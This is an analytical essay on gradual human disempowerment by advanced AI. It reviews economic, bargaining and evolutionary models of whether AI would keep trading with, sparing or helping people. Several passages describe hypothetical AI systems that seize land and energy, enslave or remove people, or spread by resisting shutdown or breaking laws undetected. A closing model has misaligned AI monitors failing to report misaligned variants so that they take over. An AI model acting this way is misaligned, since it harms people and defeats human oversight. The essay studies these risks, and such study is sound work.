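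The proof also assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs. If production also needs land or energy, people in the zone would compete with the AI economy for them, and the proof fails. Restrepo replies that AI would help expand the supply of both, and that people own the land and would collect the rent, though this holds only while property law protects them.

Both models are theoretical, and no economy has come close enough to full automation to test them. In both, full automation drives labour's share of income towards zero. How much people could still buy depends on what else is scarce.

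### States and cultures

Governments depend on people for money, force and administration. Kulveit and colleagues argue that states extended schooling and political rights partly because they needed skilled workers and motivated soldiers. Even a dictator needs police who obey, and police can refuse. If AI systems generate most of the revenue and do most of the policing, a government loses less by ignoring its citizens, and it may be able to predict protests and stop them before they start. AI systems might also draft and interpret so much of the law that nobody could follow it without help.

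The best historical evidence here comes from rentier states, which rely on income such as oil revenue and need little tax from their citizens. These states tend to be less responsive to their citizens. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) describes most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as living in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where oil has paid for public jobs and subsidies while citizens have had little say in government. Rentier states are therefore better evidence that people would lose influence than that they would become destitute. The comparison is also incomplete, because oil states still need human soldiers and officials.

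Culture used to depend on people to spread ideas, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear along with their communities. Once AI systems write, select and pass on much of a culture, harmful ideas could thrive without people to spread them. Kulveit and colleagues give an example, though they grant that the harm was slight. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a volatile personality called Sydney. Users and journalists wrote about it, their writing entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in another company's model.

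Of the three systems, culture has the weakest evidence. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that people might never notice a cultural loss, because culture forms the preferences by which they would judge it. If so, a lack of complaints is no evidence that all is well, but the claim is also very hard to test. Harm to individual users is easier to study. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines real use of language models for cases where they distort a user's picture of reality or value judgements. It treats these cases as separate from the permanent, structural loss that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

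### How a loss in one place weakens defences elsewhere

Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence between markets, states and public opinion works equally well for good and bad ends, so states may fail to restrain markets, and public opinion may fail to restrain either. For decades, the tobacco industry used its money to shape legislation and attitudes to smoking. A company that profits from replacing workers could use its money in the same way.

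A successful defence can also move the danger somewhere else. Suppose AI has taken most jobs, and the government taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income. People can eat, but they depend on the government for their livelihood while it no longer depends on them for revenue, which shifts economic influence from citizens to the state. Likewise, a government with the power to protect people from manipulative AI content also has more power over what they hear. Giving voters more direct control would make the government more vulnerable to whatever shapes their opinions.

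*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) adds that people could lose power through policy myopia, the habit of dealing with visible crises before slow structural risks. If AI systems amplify whatever is most alarming, each crisis draws money and analysts away from prevention, until institutions can no longer plan ahead or contest what AI systems recommend. By then, the systems' objectives have locked in the values of an earlier period. In Sahoo's simulations, the loss of these abilities becomes irreversible in 15 to 20 years, or in 25 to 35 with standard safeguards. Emergencies already crowd out prevention in ordinary government, but the point of no return is conjecture because the simulations rely on assumed rates that nobody has measured.

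### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of loss. In relative disempowerment, people may stay rich or get richer while their share of influence shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs or keep basic freedoms.

| System | Relative disempowerment | Absolute disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Living standards may rise while AI systems make most economic decisions | People cannot afford land, energy or other necessities |
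| State | Elections continue and services improve, but neither voters nor politicians really control policy | The state treats people as a threat and shuts them out of government |
| Culture | Human culture flourishes at the margins, as many Indigenous cultures in North America do now | People cannot understand the culture around them, or AI systems manipulate them through it |

Relative disempowerment is survival without influence. As 80,000 Hours notes, some versions of it could look like a utopia. Absolute disempowerment can kill.

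People could die because they can no longer afford necessities. AI companies, or AI systems acting for themselves, find more profitable uses for land, energy and raw materials than feeding and housing people, and bid up their prices. People whose wages have collapsed cannot match the bids. As they buy less, firms stop maintaining the supply chains that serve them, and some necessities become unavailable at any price they can pay. In a scenario from *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), landowners in one region after another cover farmland with solar panels because farming pays less. The remaining people protest but have no economic or political power, and most starve within a few years of the world giving up agriculture.

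Richer buyers have often outbid poorer ones for land and food. Farmers sell fields to developers, and Ireland exported food during the famine of the 1840s. But non-human buyers have never outbid a whole population, and they would not necessarily do so. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (Song, 2026) models an economy with one good that automation makes cheap and another, such as land, in fixed supply. In the model, land rents rise only if total spending on the cheap good falls. If buyers respond to the low price by using so much more of the good that they spend more on it in total, they have less left to bid for land, and rents fall.

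In Song's model, the share of land a person gets to use is a weighted average of their share of purchasing power and their share of land ownership. Someone who has no wages but owns a field is therefore much safer than someone who has neither. The model includes no government that might seize the field and no buyers who always want more land, as AI systems do in the pessimistic scenario.

Broad automation and weak institutions would therefore be enough to cause relative disempowerment. For mass death to follow, AI would also have to compete with people for the resources they live on, and both income support and property rights would have to fail for most people. Even then, small communities that grew their own food might survive for a long time if no one took their land.

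### Would obedient AI help people resist?

This argument applies even if AI systems do what their users ask. Such systems might notice that people were losing influence, warn them and help them organise. 80,000 Hours lists a version of this as one reason to think the problem is less pressing: if humanity avoids the other dangers of AI, advanced AI will help it deal with this one.

However, a warning does not change the incentives. An AI adviser may warn a company that universal automation will ruin its customers, but the company could still go bankrupt if it keeps its staff when its rivals do not. Kulveit and colleagues therefore argue that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions is not enough.

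A lot depends on whether better advice for everyone makes collective problems easier to solve. If several states in an arms race each had a superhuman AI diplomat, the diplomats might draft a treaty that every side can verify. They might also invent new ways to commit first, or advise against any deal that could leave their own side weaker later. Nobody knows which would prevail. Obedient AI does make people less likely to lose influence without noticing. If it also led them to agree on limits, they would be steering the transition, so this objection is partly a prediction that somebody will steer.

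### Could voters act first?

People in democracies could still use their votes to secure a share of AI's output before their labour loses its value. Growiec and colleagues compare the main proposals. If AI can do all essential work, they expect nearly all income to go to the owners of physical capital such as computers and robots, so only policies that redistribute this capital or the income from it would reduce inequality for long. They favour universal basic capital, which gives everyone a stake in it, or a universal basic income funded by taxes on capital. Ownership is already very unequal. The American Gini coefficient is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for public shareholdings, where 0 is perfect equality and 1 means that one person has everything.

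Their conclusion assumes that AI is aligned with people and that the government has somebody to tax. In their model, profits that go to foreign owners or to autonomous AI systems have the same effect on a country's residents, who receive neither. A country without its own AI companies or data centres might have little to redistribute.

Redistribution also makes people dependent on the state, but it matters whether democratic institutions come first. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil, and it has stayed one while saving much of the revenue in a public fund. This suggests that institutions established before a windfall can survive it, which supports the token-tax paper's case for passing such taxes early. Basic capital may be somewhat safer than basic income, because a government can end a transfer by not paying it but has to confiscate assets that people already own.

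Early action is less likely if wages are still growing shortly before they collapse, as they are in Korinek and Suh's 20-year scenario. Voters would then have little reason to worry when their power to demand a share of the gains was greatest. Countries that taxed AI or limited its use might also fall behind those that did not. Kulveit and colleagues expect such limits to serve mostly as stopgaps, because the more value a limit sacrifices, the more firms gain by evading it.

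### What gradual accounts leave out

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment treat people as onlookers. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues model only feedback that makes matters worse and neglect how societies push back. People interpret what is happening to them, organise, and tend to resist when they feel that someone is threatening a freedom they value, a response psychologists call reactance. Early decisions can also set countries on different paths, so the European Union, China and the United States may not all decline together. Jedlička expects that fear of advanced AI could transform politics before the technology arrives, a change he calls a social singularity.

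He cites as precedents the Luddites, who were English textile workers who broke machines in 1811–12, and the farm workers who destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of 1830–34. He adds that the people whose jobs AI threatens are often skilled professionals, who may be better at organising. Hollywood's writers have already gone on strike for rules on the use of AI.

The criticism is fair about how smooth the decline would be, but Kulveit and colleagues do discuss revolt, and they expect AI-run security forces to suppress it. The precedents also support both sides. Jedlička concedes that the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived, and the machines stayed. British workers later won better terms through unions and the vote, but factories still needed them then. Differences between countries help only if those that keep people in charge can compete with those that don't.

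Jedlička accepts that some paths may still end in disempowerment, possibly permanent, but gives no probabilities. His critique is a good reason to expect conflict rather than a quiet, gradual loss of control, and conflict has its own dangers. It is a weaker reason to expect people to win, since they would be resisting while employers and governments needed them less and less.

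## What people could still offer or withhold once AI is more capable

People who lose their jobs to AI might still have something to sell. Under the principle of comparative advantage, which David Ricardo set out in 1817, two parties can both gain from trade even if one is worse at everything. If this holds for superintelligence, AI systems that don't care about people at all might keep trading with them out of self-interest.

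### How a weaker party gains from trade

*The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (Yudkowsky, 2024) illustrates the principle with two imaginary countries that each want 30 hotdogs and 30 buns.

| | Time to make 10 hotdogs | Time to make 15 buns | Total hours without trade | Total hours with trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 hours | 4 hours | 26 | 25 |
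| Sylvania | 10 hours | 10 hours | 50 | 45 |

Freedonia makes both hotdogs and buns faster than Sylvania. But in the time each country takes to make one hotdog, Freedonia could make 2.25 buns and Sylvania only 1.5. Sylvania gives up fewer buns per hotdog, so it has a comparative advantage in hotdogs. If it trades 15 hotdogs for 30 of Freedonia's buns, both countries eat as much as before and work less. Any price between 1.5 and 2.25 buns per hotdog would benefit both.

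*Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, by the economics writer Noah Smith (2024), applies this to a future in which AI is better than people at every task. AI needs compute, which is always finite, while human brains and muscles use none. He supposes that a given amount of compute produces $1,000 of value if used for a medical appointment and $2,000 if used for electrical engineering. A human doctor's appointment is worth $200. The AI is five times better as a doctor, but society does best if the AI does the engineering and the human sees the patient, which yields $2,200 in total.

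Readers objected that compute would become extremely cheap. Smith replies that abundant AI would also make society richer and so raise demand for whatever AI does best. Using AI for anything less valuable would still have a high opportunity cost (the value of the best alternative use). If income per head reached $10 million, people might readily pay $2,000 to see a human doctor.

Smith calls this outcome possible but not guaranteed, because it requires a limit that applies to AI and not to people. Compute is such a limit, but energy isn't, since people need it too. If AI companies could turn more energy directly into more compute, they might bid up its price until people could not afford food. Smith gives two partial precedents. Agribusiness uses most of the Colorado River's water, which sometimes leaves nearby households short, and historians think growing cash crops worsened a famine that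 killed millions in India in the late 1800s.

Smith doubts that this would happen to humanity as a whole. He expects governments to prevent it, and he thinks the difficulty of making chips limits AI more than energy does. His evidence is Rock's law, the observation that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. This is weak evidence because each new factory also produces far more computing power, and the price of a computation has fallen for decades. AI could also learn to design and build the factories. When Smith reposted the essay in 2026, he read it as a case for laws that stop data centres from taking too much of the energy and land people need. Such laws would be a collective choice about AI's share of resources, so his hopeful scenario now includes some steering.

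### What a wage has to buy

Yudkowsky accepts the theorem of comparative advantage but denies that it implies human survival. The calculation assumes that the workers on both sides continue to exist, whatever it costs to keep them. Horses never lost their comparative advantage in pulling things, but most of them were no longer worth the cost of keeping.

In his two-country example, Freedonia saves one hour of work by trading with Sylvania. If it instead took Sylvania's land and sent its own workers there, they would make 75 hotdogs in the 45 hours that Sylvanians need to make 45. Freedonia therefore gains much more by taking the land than by trading, unless something prevents it from doing so.

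People could also lose out without any theft. Suppose Freedonia becomes 3,600 times faster at both jobs. It still gives up 2.25 buns for each hotdog it makes, so Sylvania keeps its comparative advantage and can buy as many buns as before. But an hour of Sylvanian work now saves Freedonia at most 0.6 seconds. If both countries want the same fields, Freedonia can outbid Sylvania for all of them. People's wages could therefore still buy as much of the goods that AI makes cheap, but far less land and energy.

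*On comparative advantage and AGI* argues that comparative advantage determines who should do which task to maximise output, but not what anyone earns. Around 20% of people in Africa are undernourished today, though each of them has a comparative advantage in something.

Comparative advantage doesn't guarantee people any particular jobs, either. Restrepo points out that in Ricardo's theory, only one of two countries has to specialise. If the other is large enough, it makes both goods, and its own costs set their relative price. An AI economy would be the large country, so it could do every kind of essential work itself, which would limit human pay to the cost of the compute needed to do the same work.

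Pay could fall well before that. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) models firms that can hire AI with only average human competence and an average human ability to coordinate others. In the model, comparative advantage keeps everyone employed, but specialists' wages fall 30% (from 4.15 to 2.90) and coordinators' wages fall 46% (from 2.41 to 1.30). Because firms can copy AI, output expands and its price drops.

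People may remain useful longest in physical work. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) builds on the observation that machines often need enormous computation for things people find effortless, such as walking and handling objects, and relatively little for mathematics. If essential physical tasks take enough compute, people could go on doing them for a long time and keep a positive share of national income. They would keep it forever only if compute stopped growing or machines could never do those tasks. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) gives a bleaker forecast, in which people keep an advantage only in two shrinking areas, physical work and work whose results are hard to measure, and it describes even these as precarious.

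### How much AI has to need people

These arguments leave open how useful people must be to AI for trade to keep them well off. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, answers this with a model in which the human population and the AI population divide one unit of resources. People get a share x, and AI gets the rest. People's payoff is

u(x) = 1 − e^(−sx),

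where s is how productive resources are in human hands. The payoff rises steeply at first and then levels off, since the first resources people get matter most. Before AI, people had all the resources and s was 1, which gives a payoff of about 0.63. This is the pre-AI baseline, the standard for judging whether an arrangement is good for people. AI raises s, so people can regain the baseline with a smaller share, x_h. With this payoff, x_h = 1/s.

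AI has a goal of its own, and its output depends on whether people can help:

- If people get at least a share x̄, AI produces κ(1 − x).
- If they get less, AI produces only θκ(1 − x).

Here κ is AI's capability, meaning its output per unit of resources, and x̄ is the minimum share that keeps human labour, institutions and infrastructure running. θ is AI's independence, from 0 (it can produce nothing without people) to 1 (it loses nothing without them).

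Consider an AI that doesn't care about people. If it takes everything and works alone, it produces θκ. If it cooperates, it produces κ(1 − x), which is more only when x is below 1 − θ. People must get more than x_h to be better off than before AI, and at least x̄ to be of any help. A deal that benefits both sides therefore exists only if

θ < 1 − max(x̄, x_h).

Suppose AI makes resources ten times as productive in human hands, so s = 10 and x_h = 0.1. Let x̄ be 0.05, the value Mohseni uses in most of his illustrations. Exchange can then keep people at or above the baseline only while AI's independence is below 0.9.

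| AI's independence, θ | Largest share AI would give up | People's payoff at that share | Compared with the baseline of 0.63 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.99 | Well above |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.86 | Above |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.63 | Equal |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.39 | Below |
| 1 | None | No deal | Depends on what AI leaves them |

The limit depends on the other two numbers. If human society needed a fifth of all resources to function, AI would have to give up that much before it got any help, and the limit would fall to 0.8. If AI made resources only three times as productive for people, people would need a third of all resources, and the limit would be about 0.67. Technology that lets people live well on fewer resources therefore prolongs the period in which trade can support them.

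AI's capability, κ, does not appear in the condition because it multiplies what AI can produce alone and what it can produce with help by the same amount. At θ = 0.5, cooperation doubles AI's output per unit of resources, whether κ is 10 or 10,000. A highly capable AI that relied on human-run power stations would therefore have reason to pay for them, even though a much weaker AI that needed nobody would not. In practice, independence will probably rise with capability, since more capable AI can do more of the work that people do now. Mohseni assumes this without deriving it. AI's dependence might never end if new tasks that only people could do kept appearing.

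Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, thinks an AI population that could survive and grow indefinitely without people is plausible within 5 to 10 years. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, who debated her in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, thinks it might never happen. Her milestone is easier to reach than the limit of 0.9 in the example. AI systems that could barely sustain themselves might still produce several times as much with human help, so people could have something valuable to sell for years after AI reaches her milestone.

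### Deals that leave people worse off

Even when a good deal is possible, people may not get it. In bargaining theory, each side can count only on its disagreement point, which is what it would have if the two sides stopped cooperating. For people, this could be much less than they had before AI, since AI could take their land and energy or outbid them for both. Mohseni sets people's disagreement point d at (1 − δ) times the pre-AI baseline, where δ is the fraction they would lose. The two sides then agree on the share x that maximises

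(people's payoff − d)^(1−p) × (AI's payoff − AI's disagreement point)^p,

where p is AI's bargaining power, which reflects advantages such as patience and speed. What people had before AI matters here only through what they would keep if talks failed.

In the same example, with s = 10 and x̄ = 0.05, suppose people would lose half their baseline payoff if bargaining failed. An AI with nearly all the bargaining power would leave them a share of about 0.05, just enough to keep them working. Since resources are ten times as productive, people would live about as well as they could have on half their resources before AI. This holds even if θ is 0 and AI can do nothing without them, much as an employer who depends on its workers may still pay them only enough to bring them to work.

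People would do better if keeping human society functioning took a large share of resources. If it took a fifth of all resources, the same AI would have to provide them, and people would live as if they had twice their pre-AI resources. That protection disappears once AI no longer needs human society.

Mohseni tried 16,384 combinations of assumptions. A deal that benefited both sides existed in 62.3% of them, but the bargain left people above the baseline in only 36.8%, and the AI's bargaining power accounts for the difference. These figures depend on the ranges he chose and are not probabilities. In a separate illustration, where independence and bargaining power rise together and s is 3, exchange stops keeping people above the baseline when independence reaches about 0.34, although a good deal remains possible until 0.67.

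People could fall below the pre-AI baseline and still survive, since humanity lived on far less than half of today's resources for nearly all of its history. The model has no level below which people die, and when no deal is possible, δ determines how much they keep. The model is therefore better evidence about when trade stops protecting living standards than about whether people survive.

People can also gain leverage by threatening to do damage. Mohseni writes γ for the output AI would lose in a conflict, as a fraction of the most it could produce. An AI that doesn't care about people will then leave them above the baseline only if

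x_h < 1 − θ + γ.

If AI is fully independent and x_h is 0.1, people must be able to destroy more than a tenth of its potential output. Suppose they can destroy 20%, perhaps by attacking data centres and power lines. If AI's potential output grows tenfold and their means of attack do not improve, the same damage amounts to only 2%, which is too little. An arrangement based only on threats would also give AI a reason to disarm people, since it would do better without them.

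### Sanctions, exit and patience

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Thompson (2026) is more hopeful, though he too assumes a superintelligence that gives human welfare no weight, wants resources and is stronger than people. He argues that the worst outcome occurs only if people cannot credibly punish the AI, they cannot move to a rival AI, and the AI is short-sighted. In his running example, an AI that makes paperclips wants zinc that people own, and can either buy it or steal it.

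Sanctions deter an AI from stealing a resource such as zinc if the AI is not too powerful. A government could fine it or limit its electricity and compute. Punishing the AI also hurts people, so the threat is credible only if they would lose less by punishing a theft than by tolerating it. If the threat is credible, the AI expects to be worse off if it steals, so it buys the zinc instead.

Even if no government can punish the AI, equally strong rivals that control other territories could give it a reason to restrain itself. If the AI takes everything, people move some of their production to a rival that takes less. For example, taking everything might yield 100 units of zinc this year and 20 in every later year, while taking a moderate amount yields 60 every year. Taking everything then gains the AI 40 units this year and loses it 40 in every later year. In Thompson's model, the AI will restrain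 itself if it values next year's zinc at least half as much as this year's. People keep enough to make staying worthwhile, although they are not paid.

A single AI with no rivals faces a similar calculation. Thompson borrows the economist Mancur Olson's idea of an encompassing interest, in which a secure ruler profits from productive subjects. People who lose everything have little reason to produce much the following year, so a patient AI would tax them and leave them enough to keep working. Thompson expects superintelligence to be patient because it has no natural lifespan and can be backed up. He warns that some safety researchers' proposals to give AI short-term preferences could backfire by removing that patience.

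He also considers an AI that gets only one chance to take from people. They could produce only what they need to live on, which would leave little to steal, so an AI that wanted more would have to pay in advance. Thompson adapts this from the economist Peter Leeson's research on bandits in west central Africa before colonisation. If the AI were unwilling to wait for the goods, it would ignore people, and they would go on living at subsistence.

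Thompson is right that overwhelming power does not by itself give a ruler reason to kill the ruled. Many conquerors have spared people in order to tax them. But several of the better outcomes he describes are bleak. He accepts that a patient AI might enslave people, and expects it would provide food, healthcare and education to the extent that these raised output. People would survive but have no influence, and their quality of life would depend on what work the AI wanted from them.

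### When AI can produce everything more cheaply itself

Apart from sanctions, all of these protections assume that people produce something the AI wants and would lose by mistreating them. Thompson defends this assumption with comparative advantage, arguing that a superintelligence might have better uses for its processing power, such as interstellar engineering, and leave zinc mining to people. That may be true while processing power is scarce, but if the AI can use the miners' land and energy to run more machines, it faces the same choice as Freedonia. In Mohseni's terms, comparative advantage shows that people add something, so θ is below 1, but they need to add more than the share of resources needed to keep them at the baseline.

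The zinc example changes if the AI can work the mines itself. Suppose that seizing them still yields 100 units in the first year, but the AI's machines then produce 90 a year, compared with the 60 it could collect in tax. The AI now gains by seizing the mines however patient it is. Suppose next that removing people would also cause fighting and disruption that lost the AI the equivalent of 200 units. A short-sighted AI would leave people in place, but one that valued next year's zinc at more than about 84% of this year's would remove them. Patience, which protects people in Thompson's model, would therefore make the AI more likely to remove them in this case.

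The other protections weaken as well:

- **Exit:** Competing AI systems would bid for human help, but Mohseni shows that they would offer at most a share of 1 − θ, which shrinks to nothing as they become independent. People who move also have to leave their land behind.
- **Withholding work:** An AI cannot steal goods that nobody has made yet, but the ore is already in the ground. Refusing to mine it is useful only if the AI cannot mine it more cheaply.
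- **Sanctions:** People can threaten damage even if they produce nothing, so this is the one protection that could outlast their usefulness. Its value still depends on how much damage they can do relative to the AI's output.

The two models are therefore compatible. Thompson's describes how even a hostile AI might behave as long as what people produce is worth more to it than the resources they use, and Mohseni's gives a condition under which trade is no longer enough. Biology offers a parallel for what can happen after that. Nearly all complex cells contain mitochondria, which began as separate organisms and supply the cells with energy. The single-celled organism *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondria after it acquired another way to do what it still needed them for.

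In AI Impacts' *We don't trade with ants*, Grace argues that theft cannot generally replace trade. That holds for skills that the stronger party lacks, but it is much less reassuring about land, minerals and power stations, which an independent AI could use without their owners. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* concludes that comparative advantage will lead AI to trade with people only if people already have some guarantee against seizure. In its example, the resources are so much more valuable in the AI's hands that it would try to take them even with a one in 50,000 chance of success, unless it expected to lose more than it gained by trying.

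Thompson briefly considers a self-sufficient AI that wants nothing from people. He thinks it would have little reason to steal from them, though its activities could still harm them, as pollution does. People might then pay it to limit the harm, and they would be willing to pay more if the harm were worse, but they would need something to pay with. Their labour would be worth almost nothing to an AI that could do the same work more cheaply. They could offer land or minerals, but only if something stopped the AI from taking them. People could still sell one another things they prefer to get from a person, such as therapy or live music, but this would only move around the resources they already had.

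## Competition among AI systems and which of them spread

Companies run many AI systems at once, copy and modify them, and soon retire most versions, but models of bargaining between people and AI usually treat AI as a single party with fixed goals. The systems people deal with in thirty years will be descendants of today's, and their traits will depend partly on which versions spread. If systems that leave fewer resources for people tend to gain more computers and customers, the AI population could become worse for people without anyone intending it.

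### Selection without a wish to reproduce

The biologist Richard Lewontin identified three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, later individuals resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. None of these requires genes or a desire for offspring. Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that AI meets all three. Developers give AI agents different goals and abilities. They also build new versions from old ones and imitate their rivals, and customers adopt some products far more than others. Web browsers have no drive to survive, but they evolved in roughly this way. Users abandoned Internet Explorer, and Microsoft built its successor on the same technology as Google's Chrome.

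Hendrycks expects selection to make AI selfish, meaning that its behaviour spreads its own design at the expense of others, whatever it intends. Suppose a company uses two AI systems, one that is easy to switch off and one that its daily operations depend on. Managers will get rid of the first much sooner, so systems like the second become common. Or suppose one firm tells its AI never to break the law, and a rival tells its AI not to get caught. The rival's system can also use illegal methods, so it will probably earn more, and other firms will copy it.

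The worry about selection among AI systems does not rely on instrumental convergence. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), the philosopher Maarten Boudry calls Darwinian selection a proven way of producing selfish and aggressive creatures, but thinks instrumental convergence rests on contested assumptions about how thinking relates to motivation. He still doubts that AI will undergo the dangerous kind of selection.

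Selection has also produced kindness, but Hendrycks thinks the mechanisms that usually produce it would not extend to people. Animals return favours when they expect to need more of them, and people would eventually have little to offer AI systems. Animals also help their relatives, but AI systems resemble one another much more than they resemble people. However, Hendrycks points out that selection works against one classic danger, because an AI obsessed with making paperclips would do badly among rivals without that obsession.

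His evidence that competition already erodes safety is weak. He notes that engineers could inspect the rules of Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, while nobody fully understands how modern systems reach their answers. Developers did trade transparency for performance, but Deep Blue could only play chess, and a system that is harder to inspect is not necessarily worse for people. He also doesn't say how strong the pressure towards selfishness is, or how hard it would be to reverse.

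### Helpfulness as insurance

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, use a mathematical model to test Butler's conjecture that machines will treat people well while they depend on them. They find that dependence is not enough, and that selection favours helpful AI systems only if people treat those systems better than the others. If helpful AI makes people richer and people maintain all AI systems equally well, the systems that didn't help benefit just as much without giving anything up.

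In the model, a lineage is a group of AI copies that share a policy, such as a model family. In each cycle of training and deployment, which lasts three months to a year, a copy either spends everything it earns on replication or gives up a fraction c of its earnings to provide a service to people. With probability p, a failure hits the whole lineage at once, because its copies share the same software, data centres and suppliers. People then restore helpful copies with probability s and unhelpful ones with probability 1 − s. The parameter s measures how accurately people target their help, and at s = 0.5 they ignore behaviour.

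Suppose people target perfectly and AI cannot restore itself. A lineage that never helps grows fastest in normal cycles but disappears at the first failure. One that always helps survives every failure but grows more slowly the rest of the time. Because growth compounds, a lineage that helps some of the time outgrows both. Helping works like fire insurance, which can be worth buying even if the premiums exceed the average payout. The share of helpful activity that selection favours is

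f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)(h_A/h_H)/(2s − 1),

or zero if this is negative, and one if it is above one. Here h_A is how well the lineage can restore itself and h_H is how well people can restore it. The first term is the value of the insurance. The second subtracts for restoration that people give to unhelpful copies by mistake, and the third for self-repair.

If failures happen in 2% of cycles and helping costs 10% of a copy's earnings, the formula gives these results:

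| Accuracy of people's targeting, s | AI's self-repair relative to people's repair, h_A/h_H | Share of AI activity that helps people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0.15 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.08 |
| 0.85 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.21 | 0 |

Selection favours helpfulness only if people target their help with more than about 85.5% accuracy, even when AI cannot restore itself at all. If people target their help perfectly, helpfulness still disappears once AI can restore itself about a fifth as well as people can restore it. Selection could therefore stop favouring helpfulness while AI still relied on people for most of its recovery.

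The results are much better if people also reward helpful copies between failures. Selection favours full helpfulness if the extra reward makes up for what a copy loses by helping. In this example, that takes a reward of 10% of a copy's normal earnings, if the reward is perfectly targeted. Today's payments for useful AI are different, because customers pay for what helps them, while the service in the model has to help people in general, as public-health work does. A firm, for example, may pay very well for AI that puts its staff out of work. Lo and Zhao describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions rather than forecasts, because nobody has good estimates of the quantities involved.

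### How the protection wears away

A lineage can protect itself against failures without helping anyone, for example by building its own backup data centres. Lo and Zhao compare how much restoration a lineage gets from helping people and from investing in self-repair, per unit of earnings it gives up. Helping people yields (2s − 1)h_H/c, and self-repair yields some amount ζ, which depends on technology. As long as helping yields more, selection favours lineages that help and do not invest in self-repair. Once self-repair yields more, selection favours lineages that invest in it and do not help at all, with no gradual decline in helping to serve as a warning.

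The protection can also fail without any improvement in technology. If people can do only a limited amount of repair work, each copy gets less of it as the AI population grows, so copies gain less by helping people. If the population can keep growing without human help, it eventually becomes too large for helping to be worthwhile, and stays too large. This applies to repairs that take time or materials for each machine, but not to a software patch, which can fix any number of copies.

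People also have to find out which systems deserve restoring. This takes effort from those who check, while everyone shares the benefit. In the model, if the benefit is shared equally, people who check have fewer descendants than those who don't, and checking dies out. If checkers keep enough of the benefit for themselves, checking can persist, but only if enough people do it at the start. Human reproduction is far too slow for this to matter much in the first decades. But the same incentive could work faster through company budgets, since a firm that audits its AI supplier thoroughly pays for improvements that its competitors also enjoy.

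### Some help, but not enough

Lo and Zhao also show that AI could go on helping people while the human population dies out. Selection favours the amount of help that is worth giving as insurance, which has no connection with the amount people need. In their model, helpful AI activity raises human population growth, self-directed activity lowers it, and both effects increase as AI becomes more abundant relative to people. Suppose a unit of helpful activity does twice as much good as a unit of self-directed activity does harm. If AI's influence can grow without limit, people need at least a third of AI activity to be helpful. But in the example above, selection favours only about 10% when targeting is perfect and AI can restore itself a tenth as well as people can. If AI can also outgrow people without their help, the human population falls towards zero while about 10% of AI activity still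 helps people.

Luck can matter a lot when people's ability to repair AI depends on how many people there are. Lo and Zhao ran simulations with the same starting point and settings, varying only the timing of AI failures. In one run, AI suffered five failures in the first human generation. This gave people time to grow in number and make helping them more worthwhile, and they flourished. In another run, AI suffered only one failure in that generation and grew faster, and the number of people fell towards zero. Helpfulness reached the level people needed within ten human generations in 52% of 1,000 runs. That percentage depends on the settings and is not an estimate of humanity's chances.

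In the model, AI that cannot restore itself at all does not drive the human population to zero, even if it helps people too little. As the number of people falls, they can repair less of the AI, so each failure destroys more of the AI population. The harm to people then eases, and their numbers can recover. In one simulation, AI kept growing, sharply reduced the human population, and then collapsed too.

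This gives Butler some support, but the model covers only slow decline, not sudden disasters. An AI that released a deadly organism could kill everyone and only break down later. In the model, the human population can also recover from any level above zero, but a few scattered survivors might not be able to.

### When systems that leave people nothing spread

Mohseni, whose bargaining model gives a condition under which trade can keep people well off, also considers what happens when AI systems differ in how much they leave to people. He assumes that each variant grows in proportion to the resources it keeps. A helpful variant leaves people a share x_a. A misaligned variant leaves them nothing, but monitors catch it with probability q and then take away a fraction σ of its resources. The helpful variant keeps 1 − x_a, while the misaligned one keeps 1 − σq on average. Misaligned variants therefore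 spread whenever

σq < x_a.

Systems that give nothing spread if the expected penalty is smaller than what they would otherwise give up. Mohseni counts any loss as a penalty, including losses caused by developers retiring a system or customers leaving it.

Suppose helpful variants give up 10% of their resources, monitors catch 40% of misaligned variants, and each one caught loses half of what it has. Misaligned variants then lose an average of 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% of their resources, more than the 10% that helpful variants give up, so the misaligned variants die out.

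The result can change if AI systems do the monitoring and misaligned monitors report nothing. Detection then falls as misaligned variants become more common. If z is their share of the population and q₀ is the detection rate when there are none, then q = q₀(1 − z), and the tipping point is

z = 1 − x_a/(σq₀) = 1 − 0.1/(0.5 × 0.4) = 0.5.

Misaligned variants die out if they make up less than half of the population and take over if they make up more. At 40%, the expected penalty is 0.12, but at 60% it is only 0.08, less than the cost of helping. The tipping point falls if the systems become better at hiding. If q₀ fell from 0.4 to 0.25, misaligned variants would need only 20% of the population to take over, and at 0.2 even a few could spread. More generous variants are also easier to displace because they give up more.

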